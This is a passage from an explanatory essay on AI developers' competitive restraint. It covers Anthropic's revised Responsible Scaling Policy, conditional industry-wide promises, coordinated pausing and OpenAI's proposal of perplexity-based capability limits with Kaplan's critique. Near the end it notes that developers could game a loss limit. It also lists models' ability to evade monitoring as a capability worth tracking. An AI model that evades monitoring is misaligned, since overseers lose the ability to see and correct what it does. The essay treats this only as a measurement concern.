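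The example is too favourable to waiting because research continues during a delay. If delaying a launch by a month delays dangerous AI by only a week, the developer gives up about four times as much as the table shows for each extra month of safety work. The example is too unfavourable to waiting if rivals are also holding back and would launch only in response to someone else, as was roughly the case for Google in 2022. The developer's restraint could then keep everyone waiting for much longer, provided that no rival launches first. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all of them do is 80% with one rival, 51% with three and 33% with five.

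People also disagree more deeply about the value of *L*, because it includes influence over how other companies behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. A developer that falls behind loses some of this influence.

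But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The influence a developer gains by launching first has to outweigh the acceleration this causes, and there is no good measurement of either. The developer making this judgement also profits from launching, so it is likely to overestimate its influence.

By these standards, Anthropic had a better opportunity for restraint in 2022 than any American developer has now. Only a few companies had a comparable chatbot then, and most investors had not noticed the technology. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that frontier companies in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer that withholds a model today can expect a rival to release something similar soon, and investors already follow the field closely. Withholding a model still makes sense when it is far ahead or unusually dangerous,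 because then even a few months' delay may matter a great deal.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main safety policy has changed in line with this reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026.

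Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," because the total risk depends on several developers. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

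The policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) quotes a further condition from an Axios report, that Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the example above, this condition means waiting when *T* is long and going ahead when it is short.

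The change was less abrupt than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. A public promise is a credible signal only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic was criticized for the change, but evidently not enough to prevent it.

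Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, thinks companies can't use the race as an excuse. According to Atlas Daily, he argues they helped create it by resisting laws that would have made their voluntary promises binding on everyone. A developer can respond to this criticism without giving up its market position by supporting rules that also bind its rivals, which disadvantages it much less than following the same rules alone.

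Conditional promises can help if several companies make them and each can check on the others, because each then knows that it won't be the only one to stop. If nobody can check, every company can claim that its rivals are not holding back, and the promises have no effect. In September 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei's plan that month was to start with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step alone, because evaluators are useful for checking promises even before there is an agreement. Amodei thought that limits on the pace of development would need coordination across the industry, and that governments would have to support some forms of it for legal reasons.

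### Agreed limits on capability

Proposals for coordinated restraint are older than the 2026 debate. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will stop competing with another careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and will help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme for use much earlier, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model had them, its developer and others would pause related work, study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

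In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman support the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also say that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the company's argument that shared rules are needed so that careful developers don't fall behind. OpenAI said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

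Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, known as pretraining. The measure is calculated from the probability that the model gives to each word or part of a word that actually comes next:

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = *e*^loss

Here *N* is the number of words or parts of words in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th one. If each probability were one in eight, the loss would be about 2.08 and the perplexity 8. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor.

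To use this measure, developers have to share information they normally keep secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That makes publication a small costly signal. It could also encourage a rival that learns it is just behind, and in race models such knowledge can make teams take more risks.

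In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives two of his comparisons between OpenAI models, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability.

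| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He recommends also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

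Kaplan's objections concern the measure more than the idea of a limit. The harder problems are political. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Rivals may also suspect the motives of whoever proposes a limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A limit that stops everyone where they are protects the leader's position, even if the leader's proposal is sincere.

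All these limits apply to what a system can do or how fast developers improve it, not to how developers release it. A company could comply and still give a model below the limit to a billion people for free. Investors might respond with another surge of money, but developers could not use it to train past the limit until they had shown adequate safeguards. They could spend it on reaching the limit sooner, on products, or on the safety work needed to raise the limit. How much racing the agreement prevented would then depend on how close developers already were to the limit and how hard it was to pass the safety tests with weak evidence.
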